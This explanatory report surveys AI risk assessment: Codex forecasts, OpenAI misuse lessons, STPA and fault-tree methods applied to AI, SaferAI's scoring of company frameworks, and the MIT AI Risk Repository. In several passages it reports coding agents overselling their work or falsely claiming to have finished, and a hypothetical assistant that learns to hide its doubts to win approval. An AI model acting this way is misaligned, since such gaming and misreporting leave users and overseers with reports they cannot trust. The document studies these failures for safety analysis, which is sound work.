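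Some of that research now exists. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning work with coding agents, cites evidence that showing a model's uncertainty, or running its code live, changes how programmers inspect the code. Explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct. Sources help people better judge when to trust it.

### Misuse that OpenAI had not expected

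Chen and colleagues judged that Codex did not make malware materially easier to create. The model struggled to write attacks on databases, although it could easily write code to encrypt every file in a folder, which is one component of ransomware. It was also worse than basic scanning tools at finding security flaws. The researchers predicted that sufficiently capable models would excel at finding the context-dependent flaws that those tools miss.

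By 2022, OpenAI had sold access to its models for long enough to compare its early risk assessments with actual use. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, its general language model. OpenAI's rules and detection systems had at first focused on misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex. Actual misuse included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play, which the early assessments had given less prominence.

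As a safeguard, OpenAI limited the length of the model's output because earlier influence campaigns had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The company came to believe that short posts spreading or boosting misleading content could be the greater risk.

These cases don't show that influence campaigns were rare, because spam is easy to notice in bulk, while a careful campaign is designed to look like ordinary writing. OpenAI asked what kinds of incidents it might still be missing. The reports do show that OpenAI's first list was too narrow. A paper by Khlaaf and colleagues, published later the same year, included the broader risk that people might use a coding tool as a general text generator.

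OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes iterative deployment, in which the company learns from each released system how to make the next one safe. This works well for medical spam, where one case does limited damage and many cases soon reveal a pattern. It's much less reassuring for catastrophic misuse, because the first case could already be the disaster.

### How the forecasts fared

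Later models soon overcame Codex's limits. Codex had failed at anything spread over several modules, but in 2026 an engineer at Anthropic had the company's model Claude translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language into another. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reported that the original had 535,496 lines and that the work took 11 days. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found signs of the new version of Bun in his copy of Anthropic's coding tool.

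A translation is easier to specify than a new program, because the old code already defines what the new code should do. Bun also had a test suite with a million checks. But the work involved the kind of reasoning about time and concurrency that Codex had failed at. In one case, Claude wrote code that released memory while another operation still needed it. Sumner had told a second copy of Claude to assume that the code was wrong, and it caught the mistake. This also supports the prediction that better models would find flaws that depend on context.

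Even specialists underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled person. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best figure would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March it had already risen from about five hours to about 12, although the newer estimate was very uncertain, and she thought her prediction much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development were also getting harder to measure.

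Khlaaf and colleagues were right that code models could speed up machine learning itself, even though Codex wrote only routine parts. In 2026, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

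The forecast of worsening misalignment is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues expected the tendency to copy bugs to persist and perhaps grow if developers simply scaled up the same kind of training. Developers instead added training on human feedback. Chen and colleagues had suggested this as a possible remedy, but they had also warned that a capable model trained on user approval might produce code that looks good and does something the user would not want.

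People now complain about a milder version of this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that oversell their work or invent excuses for stopping early. Its evidence is mostly one researcher's experience, and it's often unclear whether the model could have done better or "believes" its excuse. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 programmers who use coding agents, in which 41% said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

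The warning about over-reliance has held up best. In the same survey, 52% of programmers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, but 69% agreed that they could not keep up with the agents by reading line by line. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. In Sumner's project, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at its peak, so a short delay between requests would not have given anyone time to read the code. He relied on automatic tests and other copies of Claude to check it.

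Khlaaf and colleagues analysed a tool that suggested code, which a person could accept or reject. They did not foresee how much else agents would do. Today's agents also run commands, read files and change settings, which can delete data or expose passwords without leaving any trace in the finished program.

Programmers who review code carefully don't necessarily check these actions. In the survey, 61% of careful reviewers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People working on safety-critical systems reported doing this more often than others for six of the seven types of action. Knowing about past incidents didn't seem to help either. Of those who knew of one, 70% often approved actions without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who didn't.

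Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general, and the survey can't show cause and effect. Comparing the old and new versions of the code might work as a control, since programmers who did this were less likely to wave through four types of action, including destructive commands and requests to read passwords. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

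## Safety engineering methods applied to AI

A programmer can lose a database by approving an agent's command without reading it, even though nothing in the software is broken and the agent asked for permission as it should. Older safety engineering methods tend to miss accidents like this because they focus on parts that fail. A newer method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), focuses on the commands and feedback that pass between the parts of a system, including people.

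### Methods that look for failed parts

Engineers began using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on military technology in the 1940s (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, *From Silos to Systems*, 2024). The team lists a system's parts and writes down how each could fail, why, what would follow and what would catch the failure. Many teams then score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. For the hospital's letter-writing assistant, the team might record in one row of the table that the microphone drops a syllable and the letter names the wrong drug. The method is thorough about parts but weak on how they affect each other. Better speech recognition would reduce the risk in its own row, but no row would cover the possibility that doctors then check the letters less carefully.

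A fault tree starts from one accident and works down to its causes. An "and" gate joins causes that must all occur, and an "or" gate joins causes that are each enough alone. If an AI assistant writes the wrong drug in one letter in 1,000, and doctors miss one such mistake in 20, multiplying the two gives one uncorrected letter in 20,000. This assumes the two events are independent, but the assistant's mistakes are mostly real drug names in fluent sentences, which are hard to spot. If doctors miss half of them, the true figure is one in 2,000. An analyst who suspects the connection can build it into the tree, but the basic method has no step for finding it.

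A bow-tie diagram puts the dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The team connects them with lines and draws on each line the barriers that should block that path. A doctor's check would go to the left of "letter leaves with the wrong drug", and a pharmacist's check to the right. The diagram makes missing barriers easy to see, but it also makes barriers look independent when they may weaken each other, for example if the doctor and pharmacist each skim the letter because they rely on the other's check.

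An Airbus A320 crashed even though its parts worked as designed. Thrust reversers help an aircraft stop on the ground but are dangerous in the air, so the A320's software kept them off until its conditions for detecting a landing were met. According to Thomas (2017), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, the software required a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. After an unusual landing, the reversers stayed off for nine seconds and the pilots could not override the software. The plane overran the runway and caught fire.

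*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* draws on Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents like this are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads quickly from one part to the next. The same paper describes organisations that have run such systems for long periods without a major accident by training constantly, keeping backups and encouraging staff to speak up. STPA's inventors share the more optimistic view that better control can prevent these accidents, since otherwise the method would not be worth the effort.

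### STPA, step by step

Nancy Leveson of MIT proposed in the early 2000s that engineers treat safety as a problem of control, and she and Thomas later turned the idea into a hazard analysis method called STPA. A controller is anyone or anything that gives commands, such as a doctor, a manager or a program. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) says a controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the thing it controls, and a way to observe it. The A320's software, for example, had a poor way to observe whether the plane had landed.

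The first step is to name the losses and the hazards. A loss is anything the people involved want to avoid, and for the hospital the worst is that a patient dies or is injured. Two hazards could lead to this loss: a letter with the wrong drug leaves the building unchecked, or an urgent change of treatment never reaches the family doctor. The team then writes a rule to prevent each hazard, such as "no letter leaves until someone has compared its drugs with the patient's record".

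Next the team draws the control structure. The hospital's manager goes at the top, with the doctor below, then the assistant, then the letter. Downward arrows stand for commands, such as the doctor's approval, and upward arrows stand for feedback, such as the draft that the doctor reads. The developer also controls the assistant through training and gets the doctors' ratings as feedback. The drawing already exposes a gap, because no feedback arrow reaches the hospital or the developer when a family doctor spots a wrong drug and quietly corrects it.

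In the third step, the team asks how each command could be unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for one command from the doctor and one from the manager.

| How the command goes wrong | The doctor approves a letter | The manager orders a pharmacist to check every letter |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A letter stopping a drug never leaves, and the patient keeps taking it | Nobody checks letters after an update to the assistant |
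| Given wrongly | The letter names a drug the patient should not take | The pharmacist has to check doses but cannot see allergies |
| Given at the wrong time | Approval comes before a blood test that rules out the drug | Checks start after the first month's letters have gone |
| Lasting the wrong time | Does not apply, since approval is a single act | Checks stop after one quiet month, before rare mistakes show up |

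The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command or its result could come about. Falzone and Treynor Sloss sort them into four kinds, and each could put the wrong drug in a letter:

- The controller decides badly. The doctor is running late and trusts the draft because the last 200 were right.
- The controller gets bad feedback or none. The assistant was unsure which of two drugs it had heard, but it has learned to leave out doubts, so the draft looks certain.
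- The command never arrives. The doctor corrects the drug, but the system sends the earlier draft.
- The controlled process misbehaves. The sending software inserts a standard paragraph naming the patient's old drug.

An ordinary software fix would deal with the unsent correction, but the hidden doubt needs research. A safety team can therefore use STPA to locate research problems. STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so the team needs another method to rank them.

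### Trials on AI products and at Google

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems. One was a Dutch model that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Another was a Canadian program that learns how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give each diabetic patient, and no person approves the doses. The third was the kind of image generator that artists use to sketch scenes for a video.

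Preparation varied widely between cases. For the sepsis model, the lead author had one preliminary meeting with its developer and relied mainly on a published paper. The insulin case involved monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months, and the work on the image generators involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The team drew nine control diagrams in all.

The sepsis case best shows what STPA adds. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, but a baby could still die because a doctor misread an alert or trusted it too much. To draw the diagram, the analysts also had to ask who was in charge. The doctor formally makes the decision, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on every alert, the model's output effectively determines what they do.

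Missing feedback was a common problem. Developers often train a model on data that another team collected years earlier, and have no way to ask that team about it. In the image generator case, a safety analyst could run out of time to review the training data before launch, a problem that a list of technical faults would probably not include.

Rismani and colleagues had to extend STPA to cover losses that aircraft engineers rarely consider, such as a loss of creativity or diversity in artists' work, and scenarios in which an AI system gains abilities, through retraining or wider use, faster than its safeguards change. Their evidence that STPA works on AI is limited. The lead author carried out all three analyses, though experts and co-authors checked them. The team didn't run FMEA on the same systems for comparison, or report whether any of the predicted harms later happened.

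Google has tried the method on a much larger scale to prevent outages in its own services. In a pilot that Falzone and Thomas presented in 2021, two engineers worked part-time for five months. They concluded that doing the analysis at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took the equivalent of one engineer working for five months, a small amount of labour for a company of Google's size.

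A 2021 outage at Google resembles the A320 crash. A program reduced the computing quota of any service that seemed to be using less than its share. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it set the new quota to match. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but it sent no notice that a cut was pending. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage. Engineers had put a lot of work into the formula for setting quotas and much less into the data it relied on. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that this imbalance is common across Google's systems.

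They also write that later analyses each took only weeks of engineering time and found hundreds of scenarios before any of them caused an outage. MIT's *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis that took even less work. It examined a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Three people met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 hours of work in total, and judged the result accurate but not exhaustive.

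All these figures come from people who use and promote the method. In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, Klein also credits it with preventing major incidents at Google, but prevented incidents are hard to count. The pilot's estimate of four incidents also depends on hindsight, since the engineers knew which outages had occurred. A more convincing test would give two teams the same system and the same number of hours, one using STPA and the other FMEA, and then check which team's list included the outages that later occurred. Google's continued training in the method is some evidence that it is useful. The company began teaching it in 2021 with a class of 40, and its staff were still running practice sessions with Thomas in March 2026.

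### X-Risk Analysis: asking researchers what their work reduces

STPA needs a particular system to draw. Someone who studies how to detect deception in future models has no such system, and may still want to know whether the work would make anyone safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, wrote a guide for that situation. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They break the risk from any one hazard into three factors:

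$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common the danger is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. A chemical plant can lower the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. Similarly, the hospital could choose an assistant that makes fewer mistakes, use it only for routine letters, or warn patients with allergies to check the name on the packet.

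Hendrycks and Mazeika match three risk factors (vulnerability, exposure and hazard) to the four research areas that Hendrycks and colleagues set out in 2021. Robustness lowers vulnerability, and monitoring lowers exposure by warning operators of hazards. Alignment makes the model itself less hazardous, and systemic safety can lower all three factors. A researcher with a new anomaly detector could say that it reduces exposure and might one day help catch a model that deceives its operators.

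The multiplication signs in the formula show only that the factors interact, so it can't be used to calculate scores and rank two projects. An extended version divides the result by people's ability to cope afterwards. For an existential catastrophe that ability is zero, which makes the risk infinite. This conveys how serious such risks are, but it doesn't help in choosing between two of them, since both are infinite.

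The guide's other formula is more practical. It counts the "nines" of reliability of a system that works with probability $p$:

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

A system that works 99% of the time has two nines of reliability, and one that works 99.999% of the time has five. If a hospital sends 100,000 letters a year and one causes a serious injury, the letters have five nines. A sixth would cut the expected injuries to one a decade. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same reasoning to civilisation. If catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average, so improvements stay valuable even when a system is already very reliable.

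Hendrycks and Mazeika also supply "X-Risk Sheets" for analysing how a safety paper might affect existential risk. They do not require a direct link from the paper to a specific failure, because accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause. A paper that makes a safety feature cheaper may prevent many failures without addressing any specific one, because more developers will then include the feature.

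They are right about accidents, but the concession makes the sheets easier to game, because almost any AI paper could claim to improve safety culture or understanding indirectly. The main protection is a further question about whether the work improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. A method that makes a model safer mainly by making it smarter would do badly on that test, since it also brings more dangerous abilities closer.

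### Systems without a fixed purpose

A hazard analysis usually begins with a system's purpose. The hospital assistant writes letters, and even Codex, whose hazards OpenAI analysed, mostly wrote code. But the general-purpose model underneath such an assistant may also plan holidays, write software and answer chemistry questions, so a team could not list every command anyone might give it.

Ziosi and colleagues find that risk management standards ask organisations to state a system's intended use, but the worst harms from general-purpose AI may come from uses that nobody intended. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The boundaries of such a system are also hard to define. For example, a hospital may buy an assistant from a company that adapted another company's model, and there is no standard way to record these dependencies or who is responsible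 at each one.

Unknown abilities are a harder problem because analysts can only diagram the interactions they know about. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that analysts have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI. Its example of a safety rule is that safeguards must match or exceed a model's actual capabilities at all times. This rule is sensible, but a team cannot check it for an ability that nobody has discovered.

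Safety researchers have several replies, the simplest of which is to analyse one use at a time. Rismani and colleagues did this with the image generators, examining how a storyboard is made and published and leaving out the rest of the platform. This keeps the diagram manageable, but somebody has to repeat the work for each important use, and the company that built the model may never learn of most of those uses.

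Ziosi and colleagues credit Wisakanto and co-authors with another reply, which is to start from the system's general characteristics, such as what it can do, what it knows and what it has access to. An analyst can then ask which harms a combination of these would allow, without knowing what customers will use the system for. For example, knowledge of drugs combined with permission to send letters is worth examining in any product.

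Koessler and Schuett suggest working backwards from a disaster with a fishbone diagram, which shows the event as a fish's head and its possible causes as the bones. This suits unknown abilities better than starting from the model, because people can often name a terrible outcome before they know how an AI system might cause it. STPA shares some of this advantage because it starts from losses. A team could also add an arrow to the STPA diagram for an ability the assistant doesn't have yet, such as changing prescriptions by itself, and see which safeguards would then fail. This only works for abilities somebody can imagine. Koessler and Schuett also warn that fishbone diagrams handle feedback between causes badly, as when competing companies each cut corners because the others do.

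They also recommend using published lists of risks to reduce blind spots, but warn that a long list can look complete when it isn't.

Ziosi and colleagues sort the difficulties by the kind of work each one needs, rather than choosing between these replies. They class the neglect of misuse as a failure to apply existing methods, a failure companies could start to correct now. They class unknown risks and unclear boundaries as a mismatch with established risk management that calls for new methods.

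### How far companies have adopted them

The non-profit SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In these documents, the companies say how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each framework on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

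Scores run from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. One researcher initially scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all 780 scores. SaferAI published a quotation and its reasoning for each score, so readers can dispute individual judgements.

One criterion is whether a company commits to a precise method for working out how a risk could lead to harm. Its examples are fault trees, event trees (which trace what could follow from one event) and fishbone diagrams. The last column shows the scores for this criterion.

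| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Precise method for modelling risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 0% |
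| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 0% |

Eight of the twelve companies score zero for method. Meta scores highest because its framework commits the company to mapping the causal pathways to each catastrophe it wants to prevent, which is similar to a fault tree. xAI's framework lists five steps by which someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, but doesn't explain how the company arrived at them. NVIDIA's framework multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, much like an FMEA score, though SaferAI found no link between this and specific scenarios.

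Companies score even lower on looking for risks they haven't thought of yet. Nine score 0% on whether they commit to doing this before release, and Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA score at most 10%, for hinting that their tests might find some. No company states the risk it would accept as a probability multiplied by a severity, which an expected-harm calculation requires.

The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard. SaferAI took its criteria from a framework that some of the same researchers had written, and it described the criteria as an aspiration. It had also helped G42, which came third, write its document. The scores cover only published promises, so a company could get no credit for careful hazard analyses it ran in private, or score well on promises it then broke. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026, so that score does not cover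 the newer policy.

A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where such a framework would score 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt both without waiting for research. In risk analysis such a framework would score only 39%, and SaferAI suggests that some of the methods companies would need for this may not exist yet.

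Some promises have become vaguer. An earlier Google DeepMind framework set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example. The next version compares the pace only with "historical rates". Google DeepMind may have had a good reason for the change, such as the older figure being hard to measure, but it published no explanation that would let outsiders tell whether it was correcting the threshold or weakening it.

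## The MIT AI Risk Repository

An AI company can start looking for risks it has missed by reading other people's lists of AI risks. By 2024 there were dozens, and the same word often meant different risks in different lists. "Privacy", for example, could refer to a model leaking details from its training data or a government using AI to watch its citizens. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Queensland and elsewhere collected the lists into one public database, the AI Risk Repository.

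*The AI Risk Repository* (2024) introduced the first version, which held 777 risks from 43 documents. After three updates, the most recent in December 2025, the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 documents (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2026).

### Building the database

In April 2024 the team searched an index of academic research and seven preprint servers for papers that proposed a classification of AI risks. They also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, which brought the total to 17,288 records.

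Two people screened the titles and abstracts with a program that learns from each decision and moves the most promising records to the front. They stopped once they had seen 50 irrelevant records in a row and met some other conditions, so 9,343 records went unscreened. This shortcut nearly missed one of four papers they already knew to be important, which was still several thousand places down the queue and surfaced only after they switched to a different learning model.

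Of the 43 documents the team kept, 21 came from the database search, 13 from citations and nine from experts' suggestions. Between May 2024 and December 2025, people recommended another 122 documents, and the team accepted 31 of them.

Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they left out lists that covered only one sector or one kind of risk. They also left out anything not in English. A detailed list of the ways AI medical scribes fail would not qualify, so a hospital would need to find one elsewhere. The team copied each risk word for word from its source and gave the page number so that readers can check it.

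To sort the risks, the repository's team took an existing classification, tried to fit the entries into it, changed the categories to accommodate those that didn't fit, and repeated the process. This is quicker than starting from nothing, though the choice of starting point influences the result. For the kinds of harm, the team began with a 2022 version of the list of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. Its six areas became the first six domains, and the team added a seventh because many entries about unsafe AI systems didn't fit any of them.

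The repository's classification of causes began with a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which classified dangerous AI systems by when they became dangerous and whether the reason was someone's purpose, a mistake, the environment or the system itself. The coders found "cause" too broad and replaced it with a category for who acts. They also needed an "other" option, partly because one source mentioned aliens.

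### The two classifications

The classification by cause asks three questions about each risk.

| Question | Answer | Meaning | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Human | A person's decision or action leads to the harm | 38% |
| | AI | An AI system's decision or action leads to the harm | 42% |
| | Other | People and AI together, or the source is unclear | 20% |
| Is it intentional? | Intentional | The harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal | 35% |
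| | Unintentional | The harm is an unexpected result of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Other | The source is unclear | 30% |
| When does it happen? | Before deployment | Only the developers are using the system | 13% |
| | After deployment | End users have the system | 62% |
| | Other | Both, or the source is unclear | 25% |

The team could classify 1,480 of the 1,725 entries in this way. Many of the rest were too vague, such as one that gave "Governance - Regulation" as a risk without explaining how regulation would cause harm.

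The three questions allow 27 combinations of answers. The most common, at 18% of entries, is a human acting intentionally after deployment, which is misuse. The second most common, at 14%, is an AI system acting unintentionally after deployment, and most of those entries are failure modes.

The classification by domain divides the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The *International AI Safety Report* uses only three categories: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. The last two columns show how many of the source documents mention each subdomain and how many of the risks belong to it.

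| Domain | Subdomain | What it covers | Documents | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Unequal treatment or stereotyping of groups | 63% | 6% |
| | Exposure to toxic content | Hateful, violent or otherwise harmful material | 33% | 8% |
| | Unequal performance across groups | Systems that work worse for some people | 16% | 1% |
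| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy | Leaking or inferring sensitive information | 56% | 5% |
| | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Weak points in AI systems that attackers can exploit | 34% | 7% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | Errors that an AI system produces inadvertently | 37% | 3% |
| | Loss of consensus reality | Personalised content that leaves people without shared facts | 16% | 1% |
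| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Propaganda, spying and censorship on a large scale | 51% | 6% |
| | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Malware, autonomous weapons, biological weapons | 60% | 5% |
| | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Cheating, impersonation, blackmail | 37% | 5% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | Too much trust in AI, or emotional dependence on it | 33% | 4% |
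| | Loss of human agency and autonomy | Handing important decisions to AI | 34% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation | A few groups control AI and take most of its benefits | 41% | 4% |
| | Inequality and worse jobs | Automation, lower pay, exploitative work | 44% | 4% |
| | Devaluation of human effort | AI displaces art, writing and other skilled work | 32% | 2% |
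| | Competitive dynamics | Races that lead developers or states to release unsafe systems | 21% | 1% |
| | Governance failure | Rules and oversight that lag behind AI | 27% | 4% |
| | Environmental harm | Energy, water and materials that AI uses | 38% | 4% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals | Systems that act against human goals or values | 49% | 7% |
| | Dangerous capabilities | Skills such as deception, hacking or weapons design | 26% | 5% |
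| | Lack of capability or robustness | Systems that fail at a task or in unfamiliar conditions | 56% | 8% |
| | Lack of transparency | Decisions that nobody can explain or check | 30% | 3% |
| | AI welfare and rights | Mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient | 3% | under 1% |
| | Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion or cascading failures between AI systems | 7% | 3% |

### Three risks, and where coders could disagree

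Three risks from the hospital's letter-writing assistant show how the classification works. The easy case is the clerk who gets the assistant to write an opioid letter for a healthy friend. A human causes this risk, intentionally and after deployment, and it belongs under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

When the assistant confuses two drug names, the mistake is made by an AI system, unintentionally and after deployment. The subdomain is less obvious because it depends on how a source describes the mistake. If a source writes that "AI gives patients wrong medical facts", the risk looks like false or misleading information. If it writes that "speech recognition fails on unusual words", the risk looks like a lack of robustness. A third author might blame the doctor for signing the letter unread, which would make the risk overreliance and the actor a human. Slattery and colleagues' coders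 followed each source's wording and tried not to guess what its authors meant, so the same mistake can appear in several categories.

The third risk is that the assistant has learned to leave out its doubts. This fits under the category of AI pursuing its own goals, which explicitly includes reward hacking. It is less clear whether the omission is intentional. The assistant leaves out doubts because that wins the doctors' approval, so the omission is an expected result of pursuing a goal, but the developers did not expect it. The timing is also unclear, since the assistant learned the habit before deployment and harms patients afterwards.

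The entries in this subdomain vary in the same way. The coders marked 52% as intentional, 14% as unintentional and 34% as other. For timing, "other" was the most common answer, at 48%. These figures don't separate variation in the sources from variation among the coders.

Overlapping subdomains add to the problem because coders assign each risk to only one. The risk of an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could plausibly go under weapons or dangerous capabilities. A biosecurity team that searched only the weapons subdomain would miss any such risks filed under dangerous capabilities.

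A single person coded each risk and discussed difficult ones with the team. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. Such a test would have two people code the same entries independently and then correct for lucky matches, commonly with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of entries on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both coders labelled who acts by guessing at random, in the proportions in the first table, they would agree 36% of the time. Coders who agreed on 80% of entries would therefore score about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement.

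### What the counts measure

The database records risks that somebody has written about, without estimating their likelihood or severity. Its counts therefore measure how much attention each kind of risk has received. The near-equal shares for people and AI, and for intent and accident, do not mean that half of all AI harm is deliberate.

The repository's percentages are not very precise, because documents that divide their subject more finely have more influence on them. Based on the counts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version averaged 18 risks per document, but nine documents added in April 2025 contributed about 600 risks, or 67 each. Multi-agent risks make up more of the entries than competitive dynamics do, although only a third as many documents mention them, and one of those documents covers only multi-agent risks.

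Counting documents avoids this problem but counts repeated material more than once. Weidinger and colleagues' lists from 2021 and 2022 cover exactly the same 13 subdomains but count as two documents. Both are among the most cited sources in the database, so later authors have probably also borrowed from them.

The counts are more useful for finding gaps. The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. Only two documents mention AI welfare. Only 7% cover harm from interactions between AI agents, a risk the early lists omitted.

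Only a small share of the repository's risks arise before deployment, which may be another gap. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to released systems could hide dangers that arise during development. They count a system as deployed once end users have it, so a model that a company uses only internally, for example to help build its successor, would still fall under "before deployment".

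### Asking experts to rank the 24 risks

To find out which risks matter most, some of the same researchers surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings and reasons, saw what the others had written, and could change their minds.

For each risk, the experts distributed probability across five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. The experts made these estimates once assuming no additional AI safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic" ones, meaning measures that are worth their cost.

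Without additional safeguards, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competitive dynamics 16.6%. The other three risks in the top five were weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information.

This ranking differs greatly from the counts. Competitive dynamics tied for first place but makes up only 1% of the database entries. Unfair discrimination, which more documents mention than any other subdomain, is not in the top five. A team that planned its research by frequency would have devoted almost no effort to races between developers.

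The ranking also depends on which future the experts assumed. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic safeguards in place: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Competitive dynamics and false information dropped out of that group. The list that assumes safeguards is arguably the better guide for choosing research, because it shows where the experts expect pragmatic measures to fall short.

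There is more reason to doubt the probabilities themselves. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without additional safeguards. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. The risks clearly overlap, since a race between developers could lead to the release of a dangerous capability. The implied chance is therefore lower, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

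The definition of catastrophe also makes high numbers easier to reach. It counts a loss of $100 billion the same as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, which is far less than safety regulators in rich countries usually assume. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. They describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies.

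The ranking is also not fully independent of the literature. Many of the experts are co-authors of the study, as are Gipiškis and Chin, who both wrote classifications in the database.

The experts also judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Slattery told MIT Sloan that a key aim was to work out "who needs to do what differently".

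### Safeguards, laws and users

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the repository, has since linked other material to the repository's categories. Its Incident Tracker sorts reported incidents by domain and cause, so users can compare predicted harms with recorded ones. A Mitigation Map collects possible safeguards, from technical controls to rules on transparency. The group cautions that including a safeguard on the map is not evidence that it works. The AI Risk Navigator, still a prototype, lets users move between risks, incidents, safeguards and laws.

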